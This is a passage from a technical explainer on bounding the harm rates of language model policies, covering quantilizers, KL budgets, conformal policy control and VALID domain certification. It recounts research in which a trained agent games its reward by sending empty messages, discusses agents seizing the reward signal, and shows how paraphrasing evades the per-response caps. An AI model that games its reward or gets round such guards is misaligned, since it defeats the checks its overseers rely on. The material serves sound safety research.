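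An agent might choose to build another agent. MIRI's summary argues that a quantilizer is unlikely to hand its decisions to a system that maximises the score if the base policy would hardly ever do so. This follows from the inequality for a single choice. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm when it improves itself or builds new agents.

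### Why a KL budget is much weaker

Developers who want to keep a model close to its base policy usually limit or penalise the KL divergence, which is the average log density ratio over responses from the new policy. A limit on an average still allows some ratios to be far larger than the rest.

Let p be the new policy's harm rate, p₀ the base policy's, and κ the limit on KL divergence in nats. Merging responses into two groups, harmful and harmless, can't increase the divergence, so

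p·ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ κ.

The terms p·ln p and (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) add up to at least −ln 2, and −(1 − p)·ln(1 − p₀) is never negative. What remains is p·ln(1/p₀) ≤ κ + ln 2, or

harm rate ≤ (κ + ln 2) / ln(1/p₀).

For κ = 10 and p₀ = 10^-6, the bound is 10.69/13.82, or about 0.77. A policy can nearly reach this bound. One that gives a harmful response 76% of the time and otherwise copies the base policy's harmless responses has a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the base policy. It is about 760,000 times as likely as the base policy to give a harmful response.

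The table compares three limits. In the last two columns, the logarithm of the density ratio is limited to 10, which corresponds to a ratio of e^10, or about 22,000. These columns differ only in whether the limit applies to every response or to the average.

| Base harm rate | Bound for best-of-1000 | Bound if every density ratio is at most e^10 | Bound if the KL divergence is at most 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
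| 10^-3 | 0.63 | vacuous | vacuous |
| 10^-6 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.77 |
| 10^-9 | 10^-6 | 2.2 × 10^-5 | 0.52 |
| 10^-12 | 10^-9 | 2.2 × 10^-8 | 0.39 |

The KL bound depends only on the logarithm of the base policy's harm rate, so making the base policy a million times safer, from 10^-6 to 10^-12, only halves the bound. Guaranteeing a harm rate of at most 1% with a KL budget of 10 nats would require a base harm rate of about 10^-437.

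The developer can shrink the budget instead. The formula is too crude to show how small it must be, because the ln 2 term keeps the bound above 5% for p₀ = 10^-6 even when κ is zero. Solving the inequality that precedes the formula shows that a guarantee of 0.1% requires a budget of about 0.006 nats for the whole response. Best-of-1000 gives the same guarantee with a far larger divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, an expression earlier papers often treated as exact. For n = 1,000, this bound is 5.9 nats. A policy's KL divergence is therefore a poor guide to its safety unless one also knows which responses the policy makes more or less likely.

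A KL penalty can limit density ratios better than a KL budget can. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy for the penalised objective makes no response more than e^10 times as likely as the trusted policy does, so the third column of the table applies. However, this holds only for the exact optimum, and a trained policy that scores slightly lower need not satisfy any useful limit on density ratios.

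### When the base policy only imitates a trusted one

People who trust a base policy often do so because of its source. A language model learns to predict what humans write, and its developers assume that humans would not do certain things. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that keeping a policy close to such an imitation doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the humans being imitated.

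Part of the problem is that a policy can have a small KL divergence from an imitation of humans, and the imitation can have a small divergence from the humans, without the policy being close to the humans. Suppose humans never take a certain action, while the imitation takes it with probability 0.5%. The divergence measured in training, from the humans to the imitation, is only about 0.005 nats. A new policy that copies the imitation has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the humans, because it sometimes does something they never do.

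Limits on density ratios chain together because the ratios multiply, but this doesn't help here, since the ratio between the imitation and the humans is already infinite for that action. Measuring the imitation's own harm rate by sampling does help, because the inequality depends only on π₀(H | x). The remaining danger is in situations the test did not cover.

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns events that have never happened in the data. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and halves a policy's prior weight for each extra bit in its program. For each program that predicts humans well, a longer one makes the same predictions until such an event happens and then switches to maximizing reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two, so if the switch takes Δ extra bits to write, the longer program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times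 the weight of the shorter one.

After the event, the imitator therefore still assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−Δ) to reward-seeking behaviour that no human has ever shown. A new policy can adopt this behaviour permanently with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about Δ bits, or 0.69·Δ nats. The theorem implies that after any simple new event, some policy earns almost the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator, however safely the humans behaved.

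More training data helps very little. The penalty for departing from the trusted policy depends on how simple the new event is to describe, and more data only means that the simplest events are no longer new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

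How much this matters depends on Δ, which includes the code for a search over policies. If that code takes 1,000 bits, the switch requires about 690 nats, so the theorem is not a concern for a single response with a 10-nat budget. But an agent allowed 0.02 nats per token, or 10 nats per page, would accumulate 690 nats after about 35,000 tokens. The argument also assumes that nearly maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the agent can get it only by taking control of the reward signal. Finally, it assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which no real model can be because that would require infinite computation.

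Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that was already far from the strongest when they published in October 2024. They trained an agent to play a teacher in conversations of up to 256 tokens. Mixtral without this training played the student and also served as the agent's base policy. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on a separate program's rating of how positive the reply was. The agent's design prevented it from exceeding a total KL budget of 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

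The agents learned to send empty messages, because an empty message from the teacher tends to produce an empty reply, which counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few messages. Once the conversation was silent, keeping it silent added almost none. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could not produce silence every time, but it used nearly the whole budget trying to.

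In comparisons of the transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of cases and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. Making conversations longer with the same total KL budget did not reduce the effect. Empty messages were about as frequent as in shorter conversations with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence rather than the average per token.

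An agent can always follow a pattern within a 10-nat budget only if the base policy gives that pattern a probability of at least e^-10, or about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, though they did not measure the frequency. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the base model but not of the humans that model imitates. The experiment also did not test whether reward-seeking behaviour is generally simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. The only harm it showed was bad teaching. Cohen and colleagues note that the base model and the training were both too weak to test the theorem directly.

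### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the humans, instead of averaging over hypotheses, and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives it. If three plausible hypotheses give an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0%, the action gets 0%. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a human for help.

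If the true description of the humans is in the set, no action is more likely under this base policy than under the humans. Any limit relative to the base policy, whether on density ratios or KL divergence, then also holds relative to the humans. The true description stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if the threshold for dropping a hypothesis is below δ times the true description's prior weight. This condition depends on that prior weight but not on the number of possible responses.

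A low threshold keeps more hypotheses, so they disagree more and the agent asks for help more often. The probability of asking falls over time, since the sum of its cubes over an infinite lifetime is finite, but it can fall very slowly. If the probability at step t were t^(-1/2), the agent would still ask for help about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

The ideal version is impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities.

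### Useful responses can be rare too

The inequality applies to every set of responses, so it also limits how often the policy produces useful ones. If G is the set of responses that solve a hard problem, then π(G | x) ≤ β · π₀(G | x). Suppose the base policy solves the problem once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 1/1000 then solves it at most once in a million. A success rate of 50% requires β to be at least 5 × 10^8, and guaranteeing a harm rate of at most 0.1% at that β requires a base harm rate of at most 2 × 10^-12. Certifying that base rate by sampling would take 1.5 trillion responses, all of them harmless.

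*Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, argues that a quantilizer built from a language model is more dangerous to the same extent that it is more powerful. Selecting the best of 1,000 responses also takes 1,000 times as much computation as generating one, and provides only about ten bits of selection. Jermyn suspects the computation would be better used to train a larger model for longer.

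Small experiments also found a limited benefit. Carey trained quantilizers on human play in three simulated tasks where the score did not match the real goal. In all three, the quantilizers did better on the real goal than agents that maximised the score. However, they clearly beat plain imitation in only one task and did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task where the cost bound applied in theory. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on the best recorded games, so they only approximated the policy the theorem covers.

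The objection is strongest for tasks that the base policy almost never completes. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) accepts that a quantilizer is suitable only if it is enough to outperform a human demonstrator by a small factor. For a task that the base policy completes once in 100 attempts, a β of 50 could raise the success rate to as much as 50%, and a base harm rate of one in a million would guarantee a harm rate of at most 0.005%. The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on how much rarer harmful responses are than useful ones under the base policy. The bound is also a worst case. A score that ranks harmful responses near the bottom will make harm rarer than under the base policy, although the inequality can't prove it.

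A commenter on Jermyn's post replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other ways of pursuing a goal, not safer than the language model they start from. The commenter thought the bigger problem was that the training data may not be safe. The commenter also suggested reducing the compute needed by training a second model on the selected responses. But the inequality is not guaranteed to hold for that model, because it may give some responses far more probability than the selection did.

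Another commenter suggested improving the base policy gradually by feeding its outputs back into its training, so that the quality of its ordinary good work rises over time. If each round selects the top tenth of the previous round's responses, ten rounds again allow a density ratio of 10^10 relative to the original policy. The developer would have to remeasure the harm rate along the way. Jermyn thought this was better than asking directly for superhuman work, but found it plausible that a continuous path leads from a typical human to a very dangerous model.

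## Conformal policy control

Given the base policy's harm rate, a limit β on the density ratio bounds the new policy's harm rate, but the bound assumes that the new policy favours harmful responses as much as β allows. It also leaves the choice of β to the developer. Conformal policy control, introduced in 2026, chooses β using labelled responses from a safe policy π₀ that is already in use. The developer has an untested optimized policy π_t and wants to deploy a policy close to it whose average loss is at most α, without first exposing users to π_t.

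This is possible because the developer causes the change in behaviour. Nobody knows in advance how users will react to a new response, but the developer can compute how much more likely the new policy is to produce that response than the old one.

### Why the boldest safe-looking candidate is a bad choice

A simple approach would be to construct a series of candidates between π₀ and π_t, estimate each one's harm rate by importance weighting the safe policy's records, and deploy the candidate closest to π_t whose estimate is below α. Each estimate is right on average, but the selected candidate's estimate is too low on average, because underestimating a candidate's harm rate makes it more likely to be selected. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

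Suppose there are 100 candidates, each with a true harm rate of 10%, and the developer tests each on 30 responses. Any one candidate has a 4% chance of producing no harmful responses in its test, but the chance that at least one candidate does so is nearly 99%. A developer who picks that candidate and trusts its test result will expect no harm, even though its true harm rate is 10%. Importance weighting makes this worse because the boldest candidates have the largest weights and therefore the noisiest estimates.

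A union bound over the candidates would correct for the selection but would require more data. Conformal policy control instead calibrates the selection rule as a whole, so the guarantee applies to whichever candidate the rule picks.

### Searching from the safe end

Ordinary conformal risk control requires a loss that never increases with caution. The loss from a choice of policy may not meet this requirement, because a policy halfway between two safe ones can be more harmful than either. Conformal policy control therefore first extends conformal risk control to losses that can go up and down. The extended method starts at the most cautious setting and loosens it step by step. It stops the first time the average calibration loss, counting B as the loss on the unknown new example, exceeds α. Researchers already knew this rule but could prove its guarantee only in the limit of infinite data.

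A case with a target of α = 0.4 and a maximum loss of B = 0.6 shows that the rule alone is not enough. The table gives the losses of three examples at four settings. Two randomly chosen examples are for calibration, and the third is the new one.

| Setting | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldest | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Second boldest | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Third boldest | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
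| Most cautious | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A setting passes if the two calibration losses add up to at most 0.6. If example 1 is new, every setting passes, so the rule picks the boldest, where the loss on example 1 is 0.6. If example 2 is new, the rule stops at the second boldest setting, where the loss on example 2 is 0.6. If example 3 is new, the rule stops at the third boldest, where the loss on example 3 is also 0.6. The expected loss is therefore 0.6, well above the target.

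The problem in this example is that the chosen setting changes a great deal when one calibration example replaces another. If the replacement moves the setting by at most ε on average, and the loss changes by at most K per unit change in the setting, the expected loss is at most α + Kε. Here K is a smoothness constant, not the number of responses. At about the same time, Angelopoulos (2026) proved guarantees for settings with several parameters in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. Those guarantees also depend on the stability of the algorithm.

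For harm, however, nobody knows the smoothness constant. Conformal policy control gets rid of it by adjusting the policy itself.

### The clipped policy

For a limit β, the clipped policy is

π^(β)(y | x) = min{π_t(y | x), β · π₀(y | x)} / ψ(β),

where ψ(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1 for the prompt x. It follows the optimized policy except where that policy makes a response more than β times as likely as the safe one does. The table shows the effect on a prompt with three possible responses. The safe policy gives them with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the optimized policy with 10%, 10% and 80%.

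| β | ψ(β) | Response A | Response B | Response C | Largest density ratio to the safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 5 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33 |
| 80 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 80 |

A small enough β gives the safe policy and a large enough one gives the optimized policy. In between, the largest density ratio can be well above β, because clipping removes probability and dividing by ψ(β) scales up what remains. The clipped policy's harm rate is therefore at most β/ψ(β) times the base policy's harm rate, but it can exceed β times that rate. For example, if C is the only harmful response, β = 1 raises the harm rate from 1% to 5%.

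Calculating ψ(β) exactly would mean adding up a term for every response, but sampling doesn't require it. The program draws a response from the optimized policy and accepts it with probability

min{1, β · π₀(y | x) / π_t(y | x)}.

If the program rejects a response, it draws another. The accepted responses follow the clipped policy exactly, and each decision uses only the response's probabilities under the two policies. This takes 1/ψ(β) draws on average. Alternatively, the program can draw from the safe policy and accept with probability min{1, π_t(y | x)/(β · π₀(y | x))}, which takes β/ψ(β) draws on average. In the example with β = 10, that is about 3 draws from the optimized policy or 33 from the safe one. When β is close to zero, sampling from the safe policy takes fewer draws.

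Doubling β changes the probability of any response by a factor between 1/2 and 2, because the numerator and the denominator ψ(β) each grow by a factor between 1 and 2. This bound holds for any two policies and any number of responses, and it replaces the assumption that harm varies smoothly.

### The calibration loop

The method chooses β as follows:

1. Collect responses from the safe policy and label the loss of each. Use some of them to train the optimized policy and set n aside for calibration.
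2. Compute the density ratio π_t/π₀ for the calibration responses and for some unlabelled responses from the optimized policy. These values supply a list of candidates for β.
3. For the smallest β on the list, give each calibration response the weight w_i = π^(β)/π₀, so that responses the clipped policy favours count for more. Give the unknown next response the largest weight that any response could have, w_max, and the maximum loss B.
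4. Calculate the weighted risk, (w₁l₁ + … + w_n·l_n + w_max·B) / (w₁ + … + w_n + w_max), where l_i is the loss of calibration response i.
5. If the result is at most α, move on to the next larger β. At the first failure, stop and keep the last β that passed.

When all the weights are 1, step 4 is the rule used in ordinary conformal risk control and needs the same minimum of B/α − 1 calibration examples. The safe policy's own harm rate also needs to be somewhat below α. If it is right at α, the extra B will often push even the smallest β over the target.

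The developer can repeat the procedure with a new optimized policy in each round. The calibration data then come from several earlier policies, and the weights have to account for all of them.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let β̂ be the chosen limit and β̂′ the limit that the method would choose if one calibration example were different. Let ε be an upper bound on the average of max(β̂/β̂′, β̂′/β̂) − 1, so ε = 0.1 means that replacing one example changes the limit by about 10% on average. The theorem then states that

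expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε.

It relies on these assumptions:

- The safe policy's true average loss is at most α. Any existing policy will do if its risk is acceptable, but someone has to establish that risk, for example with a sampling test.
- Every loss lies between 0 and B. A label of 0 for harmless and 1 for harmful satisfies this with B = 1.
- The developer can compute the probability of a response under every policy involved, and a response that is possible under one is possible under all. Language models meet the first condition. Sampling only from the 20 most likely tokens can violate the second, because the two policies may rule out different tokens.
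- The choice of β is stable, and at least one β on the list passes.
- Prompts come from the same population during calibration and in use.

The number of responses does not appear in the guarantee, and the harm need not follow any formula. But the stability term matters far more for rare harms than common ones. With B = 1 and ε = 0.1, a target of 20% becomes a bound of 28%, while a target of 0.1% becomes a bound of about 10.1%. To keep the second bound below 0.2%, ε must be at most about 0.001. One replacement in 500 that doubled or halved β would violate this limit, even if the others made no difference.

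The guarantee is marginal, and if users change what they ask, the developer has to calibrate again or accept a larger risk than α.

### Where the implementation departs from the theorem

The theorem uses exact weights, which are infeasible to compute over several rounds. Later policies depend on earlier data, so the exact weight of an example is a sum over the possible orders in which the data could have arrived. With 100 calibration responses and one new one, there are more than 10^159 orders. The implementation instead treats all past data as independent draws from a mixture of the earlier policies, so it needs only one density ratio per example. This approximation is exact in the first round, when all the data come from one policy.

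The largest weight, w_max, is hard to find even in the first round because it is a maximum over all possible responses. The number of responses no longer affects the statistics, but it does make this search harder. The implementation uses the largest weight among a sample of responses from the safe and optimized policies. If that sample misses a response with a much higher weight, the estimate of w_max is too low and the chosen β may be too high.

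A developer could avoid this in the first round by using β/ψ(β), which no weight can exceed. This bound would be more cautious and wouldn't require finding the worst response, but ψ(β) varies from prompt to prompt, so the developer would still have to estimate it from samples. The experiments therefore test a method that resembles the theorem's but lacks its guarantee.

### Medical claims, data selection and token sequences

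The first experiment tests generalized conformal risk control on its own, without a clipped policy. It uses MedLFQA, a set of 4,851 medical questions from four benchmarks. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo checked each claim against a reference answer. The program deletes claims with low confidence scores, as in Mohri and Hashimoto's method, but the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. Deleting more claims can increase this share. If an answer has two true claims and one false one, deleting a true claim raises the share from a third to a half.

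The experiment used 70% of the questions for calibration and tried 20 targets between 0.5% and 10%. Averaged over 25 random splits, the share of false claims was at or below every target. The method kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often considerably more. One alternative replaces each example's loss with its highest value at any more cautious threshold. The other, Learn Then Test, gives a guarantee that holds with high probability over calibration sets, so some of its extra caution is needed for that stronger guarantee. All the labels come from a model that was already old, and the measured share of false claims leaves out any that this model accepted.

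In the second experiment, a program chooses which data to learn from. It starts with 48 records, about ten of them for calibration, and picks ten more, one at a time. The optimized policy tends to pick records about which its predictions are most uncertain. These are often unusual, and the developers designed an artificial constraint that unusual records were more likely to violate. The safe policy tends to pick typical records. On data about robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending, the method kept the violation rate at the target of 20% while prediction errors fell. In some cases the errors were lower than without the limit.

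With ten calibration examples, the experiment could not have tested a target below about 9%, so 20% is not far from the strictest level possible. The violations were also mild, since a record that broke the constraint only had a slightly noisier label.

The third experiment comes closest to text generation. A language model with 14 million parameters writes sequences of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32, so there are 32^32, or about 10^48, possible outputs. The score is an Ehrlich function, an artificial test problem modelled on protein design. It rewards sequences that contain four hidden patterns and rejects any sequence with a forbidden pair of neighbouring tokens. The researchers trained the safe policy on results from a genetic algorithm and then improved it over 20 rounds with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. They chose this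 method because it was known to produce many invalid sequences.

Without control, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80%. With control, the developers could set this share through α while the scores continued to improve. Moderate settings, with α above 0.6, produced slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the program wasted fewer attempts on invalid ones. A policy that fails 60% of the time can be useful for designing proteins on a computer, but as a safety result, the experiment shows only that the calibration works with 10^48 possible outputs when failures are common.

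On a two-dimensional search problem, the method stayed well below the 40% target, while a standard constrained optimizer exceeded it at every setting tested.

### The largest weight takes the place of the number of responses

Suppose that none of the n calibration responses is harmful and B = 1. The weighted risk then consists only of the term for the unknown next response, and it is at most α when

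w_max / (average calibration weight) ≤ n · α / (1 − α).

The weights average 1 over the safe policy's responses, so the left side is approximately the clipped policy's largest density ratio. With 10,000 harmless responses, this ratio can reach about 526 for a target of 5%, but only 10 for a target of 0.1%.

One large weight can therefore constrain the whole policy. Suppose the optimized policy gives a new kind of response half the time, and the safe policy gives it once in a million. Compared with the safe policy, the optimized policy makes each ordinary response half as likely and each new one 500,000 times as likely. The developer has 999 calibration responses, all ordinary and harmless. Each has a weight proportional to 0.5, and the worst case has a weight proportional to β. The next table shows the largest β that passes.

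| Target α | Largest β | How often the clipped policy gives the new kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 | 0.005% |
| 1% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.0001%, the same as the safe policy |

Even with a 5% target, the clipped policy gives the new kind of response 10,000 times less often than the optimized policy does. This caution is justified because the safe policy's records contain no evidence about these responses. Using the optimized policy in full would require about 9.5 million harmless records for a 5% target and about 500 million for 0.1%, because only about one record in a million shows the new behaviour.

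Longer responses make large weights hard to avoid. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training methods, reports that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with length. A density ratio of 526 over 500 tokens allows each token's probability to rise by only 1.3% on average, and a ratio of 10 allows 0.5%.

Some training algorithms avoid such weights by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios. If every token's ratio is bounded, this mean stays within the same bounds at any length, as *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) notes. But *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the mean is a biased correction for the change of policy. It also finds that weighting each token by its own ratio ignores how the change affects the text before that token. Training can often tolerate such errors, but with them a certificate would no longer describe the harm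 rate of the policy that users get.

### Risk levels for safety

Rearranging the inequality gives the amount of calibration data needed for a target α. If every calibration response is harmless, the method needs about R · (1/α − 1) responses, where R is the largest density ratio of the policy it deploys. The last row below is the ratio for a policy that makes each of 500 tokens 5% more likely.

| Largest density ratio R | α = 20%, as in the data-selection experiment | α = 0.1% | α = one in a million |
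|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the safe policy) | 4 | 999 | 10^6 |
| 10 | 40 | 9,990 | 10^7 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 999,000 | 10^9 |
| 4 × 10^10 | 1.6 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^16 |

For rare harms, the method improves little on the simple inequality. Certifying a harm rate of at most 0.1% for a policy with a density ratio of 1,000 takes about a million harmless responses. It takes three million if the developer tests the base policy with the 3/n rule and multiplies the resulting bound by 1,000. The method needs a third as many because its guarantee is weaker, as in ordinary conformal risk control.

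Calibration is much more useful when the safe policy has a noticeable harm rate and the optimized policy avoids the harmful responses. Suppose the safe policy is harmful 4% of the time, the target is 5%, and the clipped policy has a density ratio of up to 20 but makes each harmful response half as likely. The inequality bounds the clipped policy's harm rate at 80%. In the calibration loop, the recorded harm contributes only about 2%, and about 630 records bring the total below 5%.

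If raters can read the optimized policy's responses in private, the developer can use an ordinary sampling test, which takes fewer resources and doesn't depend on the density ratio or on stability. Conformal policy control is for cases where even a trial run could do damage, such as an agent that acts on live systems or a laboratory that has to make each molecule it tests. The developer can then start with a small β, collect data from the clipped policy and raise β over several rounds. Each round makes new behaviour slightly more common in the data, so the weights for the next step are smaller than they would be for a single jump from the safe policy.

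## Capping the probability of each forbidden output

Conformal policy control limits average harm over the prompts that users normally send, so it offers no protection against someone who searches for the worst prompt. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) look for a low upper bound on the probability of a forbidden response that holds for every possible prompt. They consider a chatbot that a company has built on a general language model for a narrow job, such as answering health questions. The chatbot may refuse to help with tax fraud but comply when an attacker adds a string of odd characters to the request.

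### Certificates for single responses

The developer first defines a forbidden set of off-topic responses that an attacker might want or that could hurt someone, leaving out harmless nonsense. An atomic certificate for a response y is a number ε_y such that the system returns y with probability at most ε_y, whatever the prompt. A domain certificate is a single number ε that caps the probability of each response in the forbidden set. Since nobody can list that whole set, Emde and colleagues calculate the certificate for a finite collection of off-topic test responses.

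The domain certification paper gives the example of a system that handles ten requests per second, whose developer can tolerate one forbidden response per year. It recommends a domain certificate of about 10^-9, which caps the probability of each forbidden response separately. The system handles about 315 million requests per year, so the certificate would meet the developer's limit if only one distinct response were forbidden. If 1,000 were forbidden, it would allow up to about 315 forbidden responses per year.

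### The guide model and the rejection rule

The method, VALID, combines a large general model L with a small guide model G, which Emde and colleagues train only on text from the chatbot's domain. The guide assigns a probability to the response alone, without the prompt, so an attacker's prompt cannot influence it. VALID works as follows:

1. Sample a response y from L for the prompt x, and count its tokens, N.
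2. Return y if log₂[L(y | x)/G(y)] ≤ k·N, where k is a threshold in bits per token.
3. Otherwise try again, and abstain after T failed attempts.

For every prompt x and every response y of length N, the theorem states that

P(system returns y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

If y fails the test in step 2 for prompt x, the system never returns it. If y passes, then L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN)·G(y), and each attempt produces y with probability L(y | x). There are at most T attempts, so the system returns y with probability at most T·2^(kN)·G(y). This bound does not depend on x, so it holds for all prompts.

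This blocks the simplest attack, which is to tell the model to repeat a sentence such as "The cow drinks milk". That prompt makes the sentence very likely under L but doesn't change its probability under the guide, so the ratio rises and the system rejects the sentence. To get a particular text through, the attacker has to find a prompt for which L rarely outputs it.

The threshold grows with length because the ratio usually does. In the paper's example, L gives every token a probability of 10%, while the guide gives in-domain tokens 5% and off-topic tokens 1%. The ratio then doubles with each token of an in-domain response and grows tenfold with each token of an off-topic one. A fixed threshold of 1,000 would reject a ten-token in-domain response, whose ratio is 1,024, and accept a two-token off-topic response, whose ratio is 100. With k = 2, the threshold grows fourfold with each token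 and separates the two kinds of response at every length. The cap on the probability of an off-topic response of N tokens is then 0.04^N, or about 10^-14 for ten tokens.

### Results on three domains

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three settings.

| Domain | Large model | Size of the guide (parameters) | Off-topic test responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned | 33.7 million | Film reviews, Bible text and other datasets |
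| Computer science news | Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned | 109.3 million | Other newsgroup topics and the datasets above |
| Medical questions | Llama 3 8B | 184 million | Answers to general-knowledge questions |

With k set so that VALID rejected 10% of the in-domain test responses, 95% of the off-topic test responses in each of the three settings had a cap below 10^-10. For the medical chatbot, the median cap was about 10^24 times lower than the probability Llama assigned to the same response after an ordinary question.

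The domain certificate depends on the highest cap among the test responses, so it is harder to make small. With one attempt per prompt, a domain certificate of 10^-5 for the medical chatbot meant rejecting 15% of good responses. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research, Emde and colleagues counted an item as correct only if Llama chose the right option and VALID accepted the benchmark's written answer. Accuracy fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at 10^-5 and 47.7% at 10^-10.

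The method did much worse on medical questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. Accuracy was 37.1% even with a domain certificate of 1, which guarantees nothing, and fell to 14.1% with a certificate of 10^-10. A guide trained on PubMedQA scored many of these answers as off-topic, and Emde and colleagues expect that training it on similar questions would help.

More attempts make the system more useful but slightly weaken its guarantee. With five attempts (T = 5), it rejected roughly half as many good responses for k above 2, while the caps rose only fivefold. A guide with 60 million parameters did about as well as the one with 184 million, but a guide with 27 million was clearly worse.

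### How paraphrases get around the caps

A cap of 10^-10 on a response limits how often the system returns that exact sequence of tokens, but an attacker who wants instructions for tax fraud will accept any wording. If a set of instructions contains 34 places where either of two words would do, there are 2^34, or about 1.7 × 10^10, ways to write it. The caps on these versions add up to about 1.7, which is more than 1, so they place no limit on the probability that the system returns one of them.

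The system could return the instructions every time. Suppose a prompt makes L sample uniformly from the 1.7 × 10^10 versions. Each version then has a probability of about 6 × 10^-11, which is below its cap, so VALID accepts whichever one L produces. The harm rate for this prompt is 100%, even though the domain certificate of 10^-10 holds.

This also weakens the argument that attackers must look for prompts under which the forbidden text is unlikely. That argument applies only to an attacker who needs one exact text. Other attackers can use a prompt that encourages varied wording, which makes each version unlikely without making the content less likely.

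The experiments suggest that off-topic responses get through. In the medical domain, on text taken from datasets, VALID rejected 99% of off-topic responses and 1% of good ones at k = 5.35. But Emde and colleagues also compared the caps with Llama's probabilities for off-topic responses that Llama itself wrote. With one attempt, VALID accepts a response exactly when the cap is at least as high as Llama's probability. By this measure, at least a tenth of those responses passed when VALID rejected 10% of good ones, and at least half passed when it rejected 1%.

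### From single responses to the whole forbidden set

Emde and colleagues note that adding up the atomic certificates would bound the total probability of forbidden output. They call this bound "intractable" because the forbidden set grows exponentially with length and is hard to describe precisely. They therefore use the highest cap instead of the sum.

However, the sum has a simple form. All forbidden responses of length N have the same factor T·2^(kN), so their caps add up to

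T · 2^(kN) · G(F_N),

where G(F_N) is the total probability that the guide gives to forbidden responses of that length. This is the set-level inequality for density ratios, with the guide as the base policy and β = T·2^(kN). As before, the number of harmful wordings doesn't matter, and nobody has to list them. A developer can sample text from the guide and have it labelled, and since the guide takes no prompt, one such test would cover every prompt that an attacker could write.

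The factor 2^(kN) is a problem because the bound is below 1 only if the guide's probability of a forbidden output is below 2^(−kN)/T. The table shows what a harm rate of at most 0.1% would require for a system that makes one attempt. The number of harmless guide samples comes from the 3/n rule.

| Threshold k (bits per token) | Forbidden probability allowed, 20 tokens | Harmless guide samples needed | Forbidden probability allowed, 500 tokens | Harmless guide samples needed |
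|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 × 10^-4 | 12,000 | 9 × 10^-19 | 3 × 10^18 |
| 1 | 10^-9 | 3 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^-154 | 10^154 |
| 5.35 | 6 × 10^-36 | 5 × 10^35 | 6 × 10^-809 | 5 × 10^808 |

At k = 5.35, the threshold that worked best for the medical chatbot, sampling cannot verify the requirement even for a 20-token response. Nazeri and colleagues' tree search can handle far smaller probabilities, but the useful bounds it gives are lower bounds, and this argument needs an upper bound.

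The guide's forbidden probability may be that small for some topics. In the illustration with k = 2, the cap on an off-topic response is 0.04^N. If forbidden text has fewer than 25 possible continuations at each step, the caps add up to less than 1, and their sum shrinks as responses get longer. But this calculation assumes that the guide gives every off-topic token a probability of 1%. A real guide will give much more probability to forbidden text that resembles its training data, and a few such responses could account for most of the sum.

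### A threshold that does not grow with length

The rejection rule in VALID comes from work on copyright. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares a model with a safe one that never had access to a particular protected text. It limits the log density ratio between the two to k bits for the whole response, however long it is. Every set of responses is then at most 2^k times as likely under the model as under the safe one.

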